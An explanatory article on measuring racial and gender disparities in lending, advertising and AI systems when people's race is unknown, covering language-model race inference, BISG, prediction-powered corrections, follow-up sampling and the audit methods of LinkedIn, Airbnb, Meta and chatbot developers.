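Large language models can infer race without a surname table because their training data includes many names alongside descriptions of the people who have them. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models each voter's full name and county and asked for a single racial category. Each state's main sample had 10,000 voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

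In Florida, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly inferred the race of 83.8% of voters, compared with 78.0% for BISG supplemented with first and middle names. It correctly identified 81.7% of Black voters, compared with 67.0% for BISG, but fewer white voters (88.4% compared with 91.5%). Removing the county lowered Gemini's accuracy by only one point. Its accuracy probably wasn't just the result of memorizing public voter files, because language models also outperformed BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are never posted publicly.

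Accuracy depends heavily on the model. Of 35 models that Dasanaike ran at their lowest reasoning settings, 30 beat ordinary BISG in all four states, but only one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, beat the version that also uses first and middle names in all four. More reasoning sometimes made the labels much less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% right with reasoning off, but with high reasoning it labeled 91% of the balanced sample white and got only 33% right.

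For an audit, it matters more whether the remaining errors are related to the outcome. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found in an earlier version that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and more than 65% in its richest. Gemini's errors showed no statistically significant relationship with neighbourhood income (p = 0.06). The later version is more cautious, reporting that a language model nearly halved the relationship for Black voters in three states, but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters and made a negligible difference for Asian voters.

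Language models improve estimates of some racial disparities as well as race labels. Dasanaike found that BISG underestimated racial gaps in voter turnout, neighbourhood income and Democratic registration, and that language models reduced this bias for gaps that operate through geography. The finding gives less reason to expect better estimates for outcomes that vary among neighbours, as lending decisions usually do.

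The uncertainty estimates were poor. Gemini doesn't output probabilities, so Dasanaike trained a small classifier on labels from a language model and used its probabilities to calculate an interval for each gap. The intervals contained the true gap in 5 of 12 cases for turnout and neighbourhood income, and in none of 6 for party registration. They reflect uncertainty about individual labels but not systematic errors in the classifier, so an auditor who relied on them could be too confident in a wrong estimate.

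Adding more information to the prompt could make this worse. Dasanaike warns against using information related to the outcome. If a lender added income to the prompt, the model might label poorer applicants as Black more often, and the audit would find a racial gap that was partly an income gap. In the earlier version, adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7% in a sample of 300, a difference of six people.

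*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) proposes having a language model list names common in each group, then statistically combining the lists with the groups' local population shares to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group. This could extend BISG to groups that the census surname table doesn't cover. But even well-calibrated probabilities would not remove the weighted estimator's bias.

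Language models could also help infer some attributes that have no surname table. Gemini identified the religious sect of 66.5% of Lebanese voters in a sample drawn equally from seven sects. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects.

### The people missing from the benchmarks

These benchmarks can measure accuracy only for people who disclosed their race. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez note that most owners in the loan programme did not. They also had to drop loans made out to a company name, so their test provides little evidence about larger businesses.

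The "true" gaps in the test come from borrowers who disclosed their race, and they may not hold for all borrowers. Suppose fintech lenders got an answer to the race question twice as often as other lenders, for every racial group. The self-reports would then exaggerate every group's use of fintech lenders, and the Black-white gap among all borrowers would be 18.4 points instead of the 28.6 points in the self-reports. The public loan file names each lender, so researchers could check whether disclosure differed between the two types of lender. Even if it did, the comparison between inference methods would still be fair for the owners who disclosed.

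In the 10,000-applicant example with two neighbourhoods, BISG found barely half of the group B members among applicants who declined to state their race. It overestimated the number of group B members among those who disclosed.

| | Really in B | BISG estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who disclosed | 1,200 | 1,572 | 31% too high |
| Applicants who declined | 800 | 428 | 47% too low |

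A benchmark would show that BISG overcounts group B. An auditor who corrected for this by lowering the estimate for people who declined to state their race would make that estimate less accurate.

Late self-reports, like those in the health records that Gosciak and colleagues studied, can help test how well a method infers the race of people who decline to state it. A lender could test its method on customers who declined once but answered on a later application, though this would still leave out customers who decline every time.

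## Combining a small self-reported sample with inferred labels

An auditor who has inferred race for every applicant and has self-reports from a few can use the self-reports to measure the error in the disparity calculated from inferred race, and then remove it. This works if the self-reports come from a random sample of applicants, but people who volunteer their race are not a random sample.

### Measuring the error on a few people

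The estimator needs three versions of the gap in approval rates:

gap = inferred gap among everyone + (self-reported gap in the sample − inferred gap in the sample).

In the 10,000-applicant example with two neighbourhoods, the weighted estimator gave a gap of 12.5 points instead of the true 20. Suppose a random 1,000 applicants state their group, and the gap among them is 23 points by self-report and 15 by the inferred probabilities. Adding the 8-point difference to 12.5 gives an estimate of 20.5, which is closer to the true gap than the 23 from self-reports alone. By chance, both gaps are larger in this sample than among all applicants, by 3 and 2.5 points, so most of the excess cancels in the subtraction.

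Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and proved that the confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the predictions are. When the goal is the average of an outcome that most people's records lack, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by

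1.96 × √(variance of prediction errors / n + variance of predictions / N),

where n people have a measured outcome and N have only a prediction. N is usually very large, so the width depends mostly on the first term, and accurate predictions make it small. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found in simulations that these intervals contained the truth as often as they should. An earlier correction method achieved this only under very strong assumptions, such as a prediction model that was exactly right.

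In a bias audit, the outcome is known but the group is missing. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, handle this case with the formula above, which they call Predict-Then-Debias. They tested it on house prices, using satellite-based estimates of night-time lighting and road density that they could compare with the true values. In each of 10,000 simulations, 1,500 of 40,000 records were complete, meaning they included the true values. Treating the satellite estimates as true consistently overstated the effect of lighting on price. Using only the complete records gave estimates so scattered that some were further off than the biased ones. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and less scattered than those from the complete records alone.

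How much the inferred labels help depends on how closely they track the real ones. If a random fraction π of people have labels, the best-scaled version of the correction has a variance of

1 − (1 − π)ρ²

times the variance from self-reports alone. Here ρ is the correlation between each person's influence on the self-reported gap and on the inferred gap. In the example, π is 0.1 and the two neighbourhoods give a ρ of about 0.51. The standard error falls from 3.7 points to 3.3, as if 1,300 people had stated their group instead of 1,000. With a ρ of 0.9, the 1,000 answers would be worth about 3,700.

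An auditor needs to correct the race predictor with self-reports it was not trained on, because a predictor looks more accurate on the people in its training data than it is on others. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, deliberately used the same housing data for training and correction to show the effect. In the worst case, 90% confidence intervals for three of the four coefficients contained the true value only about half the time. Auditors without a separately trained predictor can still use all their self-reports by splitting them into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

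### When the labelled people chose themselves

The correction assumes that errors among the labelled people are typical of errors among everyone else. Song and colleagues consider this assumption largely untestable. To show what happens when it fails, they made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried then gave biased estimates, including the ordinary analysis of the labelled houses alone.

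The 8,400 applicants who disclosed their group are a sample of this kind. The gap among them is 30 points by self-report and 13.7 by the neighbourhood probabilities, so the correction is 16.3 points. The corrected estimate is 12.5 + 16.3 = 28.8 points, hardly better than the complete-case figure of 30.

A labelled sample doesn't have to be representative if the auditor can reweight it correctly. Kluger and colleagues require the labels to be missing at random, given the recorded data. The auditor must also know each person's probability of having a label, and that probability can't be close to 0 or 1. A researcher who chooses whom to label can guarantee these conditions. With volunteers, the auditor can only estimate disclosure rates from recorded data, which don't include the group of anyone who declined to state it. Reweighting the 8,400 to match all applicants' neighbourhoods and decisions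 gives a gap of 28.2 points.

Comparing applicants who disclosed with those who declined may not reveal the problem either. The model approved similar shares of the two groups, 75.7% of those who disclosed and 77.5% of those who declined. The groups differ more in where they live, with 17% of those who disclosed living in South compared with 33% of those who declined, but the reweighting that produced the 28.2-point figure already accounted for that difference.

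### Asking some of the decliners again

An auditor can instead draw a random sample of the people who declined. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for postal surveys. As *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (2009) describes it, the researcher mails everyone a questionnaire, lists those who haven't replied by the deadline, and makes an extra effort with a subsample of them. The extra effort was a personal interview. *Method of estimation in the presence of non-response and measurement errors simultaneously* (2014) gives the estimator:

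average = w₁ × (average among respondents) + w₂ × (average in the followed-up subsample),

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of people who did and didn't respond at first.

Suppose the lender chooses 400 of the 1,600 decliners at random, phones them, offers a payment, and gets an answer from all of them. About 200 are in group B, and the model approved 150 of those. The estimated share of all applicants who are approved members of B is 0.84 × 600/8,400 + 0.16 × 150/400 = 0.12, or 1,200 people, which is the same as counting each of the 400 four times. The model denied the other 50 members of B, which brings the denied total to 600 + 4 × 50 = 800. Group B's approval rate is therefore 60%, group A's is 80% by the same steps, and the gap is 20 points. The standard error of the gap is 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 if all 10,000 applicants had answered at first.

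The lender doesn't have to give everyone the same chance of selection, as long as it knows each person's chance and weights their answer accordingly. For example, it could telephone a larger share of the decliners in South, where more of them probably belong to B. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers designs that collect labels in several waves, which would let the lender use early answers to decide whom to ask next.

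In practice, some of the 400 will refuse again. The table shows two ways half of the 400 might answer. In the "even" case, half of the approved members and half of the denied members of each group answer. In the "uneven" case, only a third of group B's approved members answer, but all of its denied members do.

| Follow-up of 400 decliners | Estimated gap | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 points | 0.8 to 44.5 points |
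| All answer | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Half answer, even | 20.0 points | 9.7 to 30.9 points |
| Half answer, uneven | 30.0 points | 13.6 to 34.1 points |

The estimates in the last two rows count each answer eight times, which assumes that the people who answered are representative of those who refused twice. In the uneven case, this assumption brings back all of the original error. The bounds contain the true gap in every row, though with only 400 people they have some sampling error.

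This favours a small, persistent follow-up over a large, casual one. If the lender emailed all 1,600 decliners and half of them answered, spread evenly among them, it would collect 800 labels but still have bounds of 9.7 to 30.9 points. If it instead got answers from everyone in a random sample of 400, it would need half as many labels and be left with only sampling error.

### Adjusting to known totals

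A lender that can't follow up with applicants may still know how many belong to each group, for example from an anonymous survey. It can then adjust the inferred probabilities to match those totals. Greengard and Gelman developed a similar adjustment for BISG. They use raking, which rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn until both agree with known totals. They take the number of people with each surname in each place from voter files.

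In the example, BISG estimated that 428 of the 1,600 decliners belonged to group B. If the lender knows that B has 2,000 members, it can work out that 800 of them declined. Multiplying every decliner's odds of belonging to B by about 4.2 raises the estimate to 800. The lender then keeps the disclosed labels, uses the adjusted probabilities for the decliners, and gets a gap of 20.6 points instead of 24.4.

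That accuracy is partly luck, because among decliners from the same neighbourhood, the share in group B is almost the same for approved and denied applicants. The model approves B less often, but B's approved members also decline to state their group more often, and the two effects nearly cancel. Correct totals don't guarantee a correct gap. When the lender ignored the disclosed labels and used neighbourhoods alone, the probabilities added up to the correct total of 2,000 members of B, but the estimated gap was still wrong, at 12.5 points.

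### Should the auditor infer the label at all?

Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, distinguish the objection that inferring gender is illegitimate from the objection that it is invalid. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They argue that all gender prediction does this to some degree, because it can misgender people, treats gender as something outsiders can read from a name or face, and reinforces a restrictive set of categories. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. They argue that gender imputation, their term for prediction used only to audit or describe groups, can be valid even though it is illegitimate.

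Their argument depends on what kind of discrimination the auditor wants to detect. If a résumé screener marks down applicants with women's names, it is reacting to the gender usually associated with a name, so names are relevant evidence. Inferring gender from names can't measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, because it overrides their identities or leaves them out.

Dong and Wang set several conditions for using imputation:

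- The auditor defines gender narrowly for the decision at hand, such as "gender as perceived from the name on a résumé", and collects data to match, for example by surveying recruiters.
- The results describe groups, never individuals.
- The calculation uses continuous scores instead of assigning each person to a category.
- The auditor checks calibration on real data, meaning that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should belong to the group.
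- The audit brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative, such as linking to self-reported records, could provide.

Good statistical evidence supports using continuous scores. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) examines what happens when an analyst replaces calibrated probabilities with the most likely category. In the main design, the resulting 95% confidence interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value 1% of the time. Kurbucz also cites a study by Dong and colleagues of a commercial voter file in North Carolina. The file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 points, of which 11.9 came from assigning categories rather than from poor calibration.

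The narrow definition also affects which labels the correction sample should contain. Correcting name-based scores with self-reports would move the measured disparity towards the disparity by gender identity. To measure how a screener treats names that read as female, the sample should contain recruiters' judgements of the names instead.

The requirement that there be no reasonable alternative is hard to meet. In the example, adding inferred probabilities to 1,000 random self-reports helped about as much as 300 more answers would have, and a lender could ask 300 more people instead. The case for imputation is stronger when asking is prohibited or when the system being audited belongs to someone else. Some critics reject imputation even then. Dong and Wang cite Gautam and colleagues, who consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names. Dong and Wang reply that leaving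 discrimination unmeasured can also do serious harm. They discuss only gender, but think many of their arguments may apply to race and age.

### How much error can the conclusion survive?

An auditor with inferred probabilities and no labelled sample can't correct the disparity, but can work out how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change it. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, do this with two numbers. For an approval rate, ε is the average amount by which the inferred probabilities overstate membership of group B among approved applicants, and ε′ is the same for denied applicants. If the weighted estimator gives B an approval rate of w, and the model approves a share m of all applicants, the error in w is

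[(1 − w) × m × ε − w × (1 − m) × ε′] / P(B).

In the neighbourhood example, w is 0.66 and m is 0.76. The probabilities overstate the number of members of B by 120 among the 7,600 approved applicants and understate it by 120 among the 2,400 denied, so ε is 0.016 and ε′ is −0.05. The formula gives an error of 6 points, the difference between the estimated 66% and the true 60%.

A real auditor doesn't know these numbers and has to try a range. If the size of group B is known, each value of ε′ implies a value of ε, so the auditor only has to vary ε′. Values from −0.05 to 0.05 give gaps from 5 to 20 points. The gap would disappear only if ε′ were 0.083, which would mean that the probabilities added up to 680 members of B among the denied when there were really 480.

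The method also works for error rates. Wastvedt and colleagues applied it to a replica of SCORE, an algorithm that selects women for osteoporosis testing. They trained the replica on Medicare records, then used BISG and a version that adds first names to compare the replica's error rates across racial groups in a test set of 100,000. They assumed that the probabilities misstated each group's share by 5%, 10% or 20% of its size, and that these errors were either unrelated to the replica's errors or perfectly correlated with them.

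If the errors were unrelated, some differences in false positive rates remained even when the assumed error was large. If they were correlated, an error of 20% made the ranges for all four groups overlap, so the data couldn't show which group had the highest rate. Wastvedt and colleagues think the errors are probably unrelated, because having a name that is unusual for one's group, or living where few others belong to that group, shouldn't affect osteoporosis. That is plausible for the disease itself, but the model predicted a recorded diagnosis, which also depends on access to doctors and scans. If access varies by neighbourhood, the errors might too, as they did for car insurance premiums in North Carolina.

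### Uncertainty in the census tables

Confidence intervals for inferred disparities usually treat the race probabilities as exact, although those probabilities come from surveys and models that contain errors. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), on LinkedIn's system, notes that statistical error in BISG can carry through to the final disparity estimate. In a chapter of *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics for the 21st Century* (Akee, Katz and Loewenstein, 2026), Lu, Wan and colleagues propose a "dual bootstrap" to account for this error.

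An ordinary bootstrap draws many random samples from the audited records, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the disparity varies between them. The dual bootstrap also resamples the data behind the race probabilities and recalculates the probabilities each time. In simulations with 1,000 people in the reference data and 5,000 in the audit, 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true disparity 67% of the time, compared with 97% for the dual bootstrap. Auditing more people narrows the ordinary interval but doesn't improve the probabilities, so the interval contains the true disparity less often as the audit grows.

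The US Census Bureau doesn't release the individual answers behind its neighbourhood tables, so nobody outside it can resample them. It does publish 80 alternative versions of each estimate, from which analysts can calculate the variance:

variance = (4/80) × Σ (alternative version − published estimate)².

Lu and colleagues drew new neighbourhood shares from a normal distribution with this variance. They found that the extra uncertainty was negligible for most groups, because BISG is a simple model based on a very large amount of data. Standard errors for white, Black and Hispanic people stayed the same to two decimal places. The extra uncertainty mattered more with a flexible machine-learning model. On health records, it roughly doubled the width of some intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native, multiracial and "other" patients, who were rare in the training data.

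Lu and colleagues conclude that BISG's main problem is probably bias rather than variance. The dual bootstrap can't address that bias because it relies on the same assumption as the weighted estimator. An auditor who relies on BISG will usually learn more from varying ε and ε′ than from a second bootstrap.

### Reporting the result

Song and colleagues advise publishing a corrected estimate alongside the complete-case one, with the assumptions behind the correction and a sensitivity analysis. Selvaraj and colleagues did part of this for Anterior's medical-approval system by repeating their comparisons without the cases that had missing background data. The racial difference in error rates, adjusted for the clinical guideline, was +1.0 points when they also adjusted for sex, +0.1 for age and −3.9 for socioeconomic status. The last estimate had an interval from −12.7 to +4.2, so the size and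 direction of the difference remain uncertain.

For the 10,000 applicants, after a follow-up that half of the 400 answered evenly, the lender could report four things.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete-case gap | 30 points (95% interval 27 to 33) |
| Gap adjusted by the follow-up | 20 points (16 to 24), if the people who answered represent all decliners |
| Bounds | 9.7 to 30.9 points, before sampling error |
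| What would reverse the conclusion | Nothing could make group B's approval rate the higher one; a gap below 10 points would require almost all silent approved applicants to be in B and almost all silent denied ones in A |

The last row is useful even if the lender has no follow-up and only the original 8,400 labels. Suppose it wants to know whether the gap exceeds 10 points. If the denied decliners resemble the denied applicants who disclosed, the gap falls below 10 points only if at least 74% of the approved decliners belong to group B. Among approved applicants who disclosed, the share is 9.4%. The true share among approved decliners is 48%, about five times as high, so a share far above 9.4% is more plausible than many readers would think.

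## How companies measure disparities without asking every user

A company with millions of users could follow up with a few hundred randomly chosen people who haven't stated their race. LinkedIn, Airbnb and Meta have instead built systems that estimate users' race, or how other people perceive it. Chatbot developers often have no names or addresses to estimate race from, so they test their products with invented names or paid volunteers.

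### LinkedIn's encrypted calculation

LinkedIn, a professional networking site, uses AI to recommend jobs, rank posts and help recruiters search for candidates. About 6% of its US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues describe how the company still tests its AI systems for racial disparities.

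LinkedIn first considered reweighting the 6% to resemble all members. The reweighted estimates showed the correct direction of bias, but the company had trouble estimating its size, and each AI system would have needed its own weighting model. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, explain that LinkedIn also considered inferring race from members' stated affiliations, but decided against it because affiliations are unreliable evidence and the company did not want to assign anyone a race.

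LinkedIn adopted a system that splits the work between a testing team, which handles the race data, and a product team, which holds the AI system's results.

1. The testing team scrambles the self-reports with randomized response and combines them with BISG probabilities, which it calculates from surname and ZIP code. It also blurs the highest probabilities, so that a near-certain value doesn't reveal that a member answered the survey.
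2. Each team encrypts its members' ID numbers with its own secret key, then encrypts the other team's list as well. The order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so a member who appears in both lists ends up with the same code in each. This lets the testing team match the records without learning whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts each member's result, such as whether the AI system made an error. The testing team can add these encrypted results together and multiply them by known numbers, but can't read them.
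4. The testing team multiplies each result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products for each group.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get an average for each group. The system deletes the individual records.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results together. The randomized response adds little protection by itself, because LinkedIn sets ε at 4.5, which leaves 94.7% of self-reports unchanged. Osoba and colleagues rely mainly on the encryption and deletion for protection. The randomized response also reduces accuracy only slightly, since it changes the labels of about 0.3% of US members.

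Encryption protects the data but doesn't correct wrong labels. The encrypted calculation uses the weighted estimator, so the same probabilities and results would give the same group averages without encryption. LinkedIn rejected reweighting because it couldn't trust the magnitudes of the estimates, but the weighted estimator has that problem too. Among the North Carolina voters McCartan and colleagues studied, it estimated the gap at less than half its true size.

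### What LinkedIn's tests can rule out

Osoba and colleagues report measurements of two AI systems in use, and neither showed a significant disparity. One system ranks members. The test compared members in adjacent positions to see whether Black, Hispanic and Native American members were more relevant than the other members ranked just above them, which would suggest that the system ranks them too low. It found no sign of this, or of the reverse, in the top six positions. LinkedIn combined the three groups because the test needs many adjacent pairs of members from different groups.

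The other system recommends items to members. LinkedIn calculated a ranking-quality score for each of six racial groups, and the 96% confidence intervals all overlapped. However, every group scored less than 80% of the average for the full test data. This can't happen within a single population, because the group scores must average out to the overall score. Osoba and colleagues think it probably happened because the race test left out members outside the United States and in some states with their own privacy laws. The result may therefore not apply to those members.

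Requiring intervals not to overlap is also a strict standard. If the estimates for two groups are equally precise, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test requires. This strictness is reasonable when comparing six groups at once, but it makes real gaps easier to miss. Osoba and colleagues don't give the intervals for either system, so a reader can't tell how large a gap the tests could have missed.

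LinkedIn also checked its method on synthetic data, with 40,000 invented searches and preset differences in relevance between adjacent positions. The encrypted calculation recovered every difference to within 0.0003, which is good evidence that the encryption doesn't distort the arithmetic. But the invented race probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes, so the check couldn't show whether the system would detect a real racial disparity. To test that, LinkedIn could invent members with known races, give them realistic BISG probabilities, build in a disparity and measure how much of it the system detects.

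It would probably find only part of it. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain race probabilities pull disparities towards zero. If names and addresses are related to the outcome only through race, the weighted estimator for two groups gives

measured gap = true gap × variance of the probabilities / [P(B) × (1 − P(B))].

In the 10,000-applicant example with two neighbourhoods, 8,000 people have a 10% probability of belonging to group B and 2,000 have a 60% probability. The variance of these probabilities is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.2 × 0.8 gives 0.25. If the model approved 80% of group A and 60% of group B in both neighbourhoods, the measured gap would therefore be 5 points instead of 20. An auditor who ruled out a measured gap above 2 points could rule out only a true gap above 8 points.

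LinkedIn could calculate this ratio from its own probabilities and publish it with each result. Surnames should make the ratio higher than in the example. But the formula doesn't correct the measured gap in every case, because names and addresses can be related to the outcome for other reasons, which can make the measured gap too large.

LinkedIn can't use self-reports to determine how accurate its estimates are, because the members who answered the survey differ systematically from those who didn't. Respondents seem to be much more senior than other members. The encrypted system estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members hold senior roles, while an internal analysis of self-reports alone gave 34.6% and 33.4%. The two gaps are similar, at 1.4 and 1.2 points, but if the estimation method diluted the first, the gap among all members could be considerably larger.

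The survey would be a better check on BISG if LinkedIn calculated each disparity twice for the same respondents, once using their self-reports and once using BISG. Osoba and colleagues compared BISG probabilities with self-reports and found that adding first names barely helped, but they measured the accuracy of the probabilities, not of any disparity calculated from them. The confidence intervals also don't account for BISG's errors.

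### Airbnb and the race that hosts perceive

Black guests on Airbnb reported that hosts turned them away because of their race. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, launched in 2020, therefore measures perceived race, the race that other people would think a guest is.

Perceived race can be a better measure than self-report here, because a host who discriminates by sight reacts to a guest's appearance. Suppose hosts accept 95% of guests they perceive as white and 90% of those they perceive as Black, but a tenth of the guests who identify as Black look white to them. Measured by self-report, the acceptance rate for Black guests would be 90.5% and the gap would be 4.5 points, which understates the 5-point gap by perceived race. Dong and Wang similarly argue for measuring the gender a name suggests when a résumé screener reacts to names.

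*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside partner, whose staff judge each guest's perceived race. Airbnb doesn't allow the partner to use face-analysis software. In preliminary research, Airbnb found BISG too inaccurate to measure the gap in acceptance rates precisely.

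Airbnb takes several steps to avoid learning the perceived race of any particular guest. It replaces account numbers with random ones and encrypts names and photos so that only the partner can read them. It also groups guests with similar counts of acceptances and rejections, replaces each guest's counts with the group's averages, and removes outliers. If everyone in a group has the same perceived race, Airbnb changes one person's label at random, because otherwise anyone who knew a guest was in the group would know that guest's label.

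These steps make the measurement less precise. In simulations with groups of at least 5 or 10 guests, the smallest change in the acceptance gap that Airbnb could reliably detect rose by up to 20%, or 0.25 percentage points. Averaging can also shrink the measured gap slightly. If a Black guest with two rejections and a white guest with one are in the same group, the data will show 1.5 rejections for each.

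Airbnb's published results cover booking success, the share of attempted reservations that go through. Fortune (2022) reports that the 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. The *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (Airbnb, 2024) compares the 2021 figures with those for 2023.

| Perceived race | Booking success, 2021 | Booking success, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
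| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The gap in booking failure rates between Black and white guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, which Airbnb describes as nearly cut in half. The relative difference fell less. Guests perceived as Black were 46% more likely than white guests to have a booking fail in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 37% more likely in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

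Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to its own changes, such as letting more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require a host's approval. A comparison of two years can't show how much those changes contributed. The gap isn't a direct measure of discrimination by hosts, since booking success includes Instant Book reservations. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were also less likely to have reviews, and guests without reviews are less likely to succeed in booking.

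The partner's labels may also differ from what hosts perceive. Before Lighthouse began, Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's profile photo until the booking was confirmed. Hosts therefore see a guest's first name when deciding on a request, but not the photo that the partner sees along with the name. To measure how hosts react to names, Airbnb would need labels based on names alone. Labels that use photos are better for checking whether people who look Black do worse for any reason, including a lack of reviews.

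Airbnb still seems to be using Lighthouse. Its *2024 update* (2024), which was still on the company's website in September 2026, describes Lighthouse as a current tool and the 2024 report as the latest.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates race to adjust who sees housing ads. In June 2022 it settled a US Justice Department case about discrimination in these ads. The settlement required a Variance Reduction System, which brings the racial and gender mix of the people who see a housing ad closer to that of the people eligible to see it.

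According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and ZIP codes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Its settlement with the US Justice Department covers differences between the audience eligible to see an ad and the audience that actually sees it. Among ads shown at least 1,000 times, the difference must be below 10% for 81% of ads by race and for 91.7% by gender. Nearly one in five of these ads can therefore miss the 10% limit for race without violating the settlement.

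Badrinarayanan and colleagues compare the companies' privacy protections. Meta adds random noise to its totals, while LinkedIn scrambles the self-reports before calculating anything. Meta and Airbnb rely on outside organizations to help process the data, whereas LinkedIn processes it internally.

Noise in the totals is easy to allow for, but Meta's estimates could contain a much larger, undetected error. Suppose the 10,000 applicants in the neighbourhood example are all eligible to see an ad, and Meta shows it to half the people in each neighbourhood. If Meta estimated race from neighbourhood alone, it would conclude that group B makes up 20% of the audience, the same as its share of eligible people. But all 4,000 viewers in North could belong to group A, along with 800 of the 1,000 viewers in South, which would make group B's real share 4%.

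This is an extreme case, and using surnames in the estimate would make it less likely. But the error matters more when a system adjusts itself to meet a target. If too few members of group B saw an ad, Meta's system could raise their estimated share by showing the ad to more people in South, even if all the extra viewers belonged to group A.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the targets in January 2023, and the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, issued its first report on Meta's compliance figures that June. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to show a court that it meets the targets.

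### Changing the name in a chatbot request

A chatbot's developer can measure one kind of bias without knowing its users' race by giving the chatbot the same request twice, changing only the user's name, and comparing the answers. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's researchers did this with ChatGPT, using names associated with different genders and racial groups. They used another language model to identify differences that reflected harmful stereotypes. These differences appeared in around 0.1% of responses overall and up to about 1% for some tasks in an older model.

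Unlike a comparison of real users, the test changes only the name, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the name. But names can also suggest age or social class, so the developer should use many names for each group.

The results can also depend on the rest of the request, so a developer who tests only simple prompts can miss bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models that screened job candidates. Instructions not to discriminate removed the bias in simple prompts, but it returned when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

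Bogen says tests with fictional names measure bias in representations of people, which can differ widely from the disparities real users experience. Suppose a chatbot gives good answers to 90% of requests in standard English and 80% of requests in a dialect, whatever the user's name. If half of group B's requests are in the dialect and none of group A's are, group B gets good answers 85% of the time and group A 90%. A name-swap test would not detect this 5-point gap.

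Conversely, if few users tell a chatbot their names, even a large effect of names would cause only a small disparity among users. To estimate that disparity, the developer would need to know how often the chatbot receives a name and what users from each group ask. Finding out what each group asks again requires group labels.

### Paying people who state their attributes

A developer can recruit people who agree to state their race, disability or other attributes before they try the product. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and recorded their conversations with 21 language models. This method captures differences in how people write and what they want, which name-swap tests leave out. It also works for attributes that a name doesn't reveal.

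The developer can also measure the gap between groups more precisely by recruiting as many people from a small group as from a large one. Suppose a chatbot makes errors in about 10% of tasks and each person does one task. A panel with 500 people from each of two groups would measure the gap to within about 3.7 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 800 people from one group and 200 from the other, the margin would be 4.6 points. Either panel could detect a large disparity but would probably miss one of 2 points.

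The main weakness of a panel is that its members may not resemble the product's users. People who join are willing to answer personal questions, so the panel leaves out those who would decline. Panel members may also write more carefully when they know that researchers will read their conversations. If the developer assigns everyone the same tasks, the panel won't show disparities that arise because groups use the product for different things.

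Asking existing users to donate past conversations would solve part of this. The job seekers surveyed by He and colleagues were fairly willing to donate data for bias monitoring, at least when paid. But people with embarrassing or private conversations would probably refuse, and a chatbot's treatment of a disability or sexual orientation may matter most in those conversations.

### Reporting people whose race is unknown

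Some companies use whatever labels their records contain. Anterior did this in its evaluation of automated medical approvals, and Selvaraj and colleagues excluded the 87% of cases without a usable race label from the racial comparison. They didn't publish an error rate for those cases, but it can be calculated from their totals.

| Race in the clinical documents | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
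| White | 757 | 7.3% |
| Non-white | 164 | 6.7% |
| Missing or not used | 6,245 | About 5.9% |

An "unknown" row like this gives a rough check on whether the people with a recorded race are typical, though it doesn't measure a racial disparity. Here the error rate is about 1.3 points higher for cases with a recorded race. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval of about −0.5 to +3.1 points includes zero.

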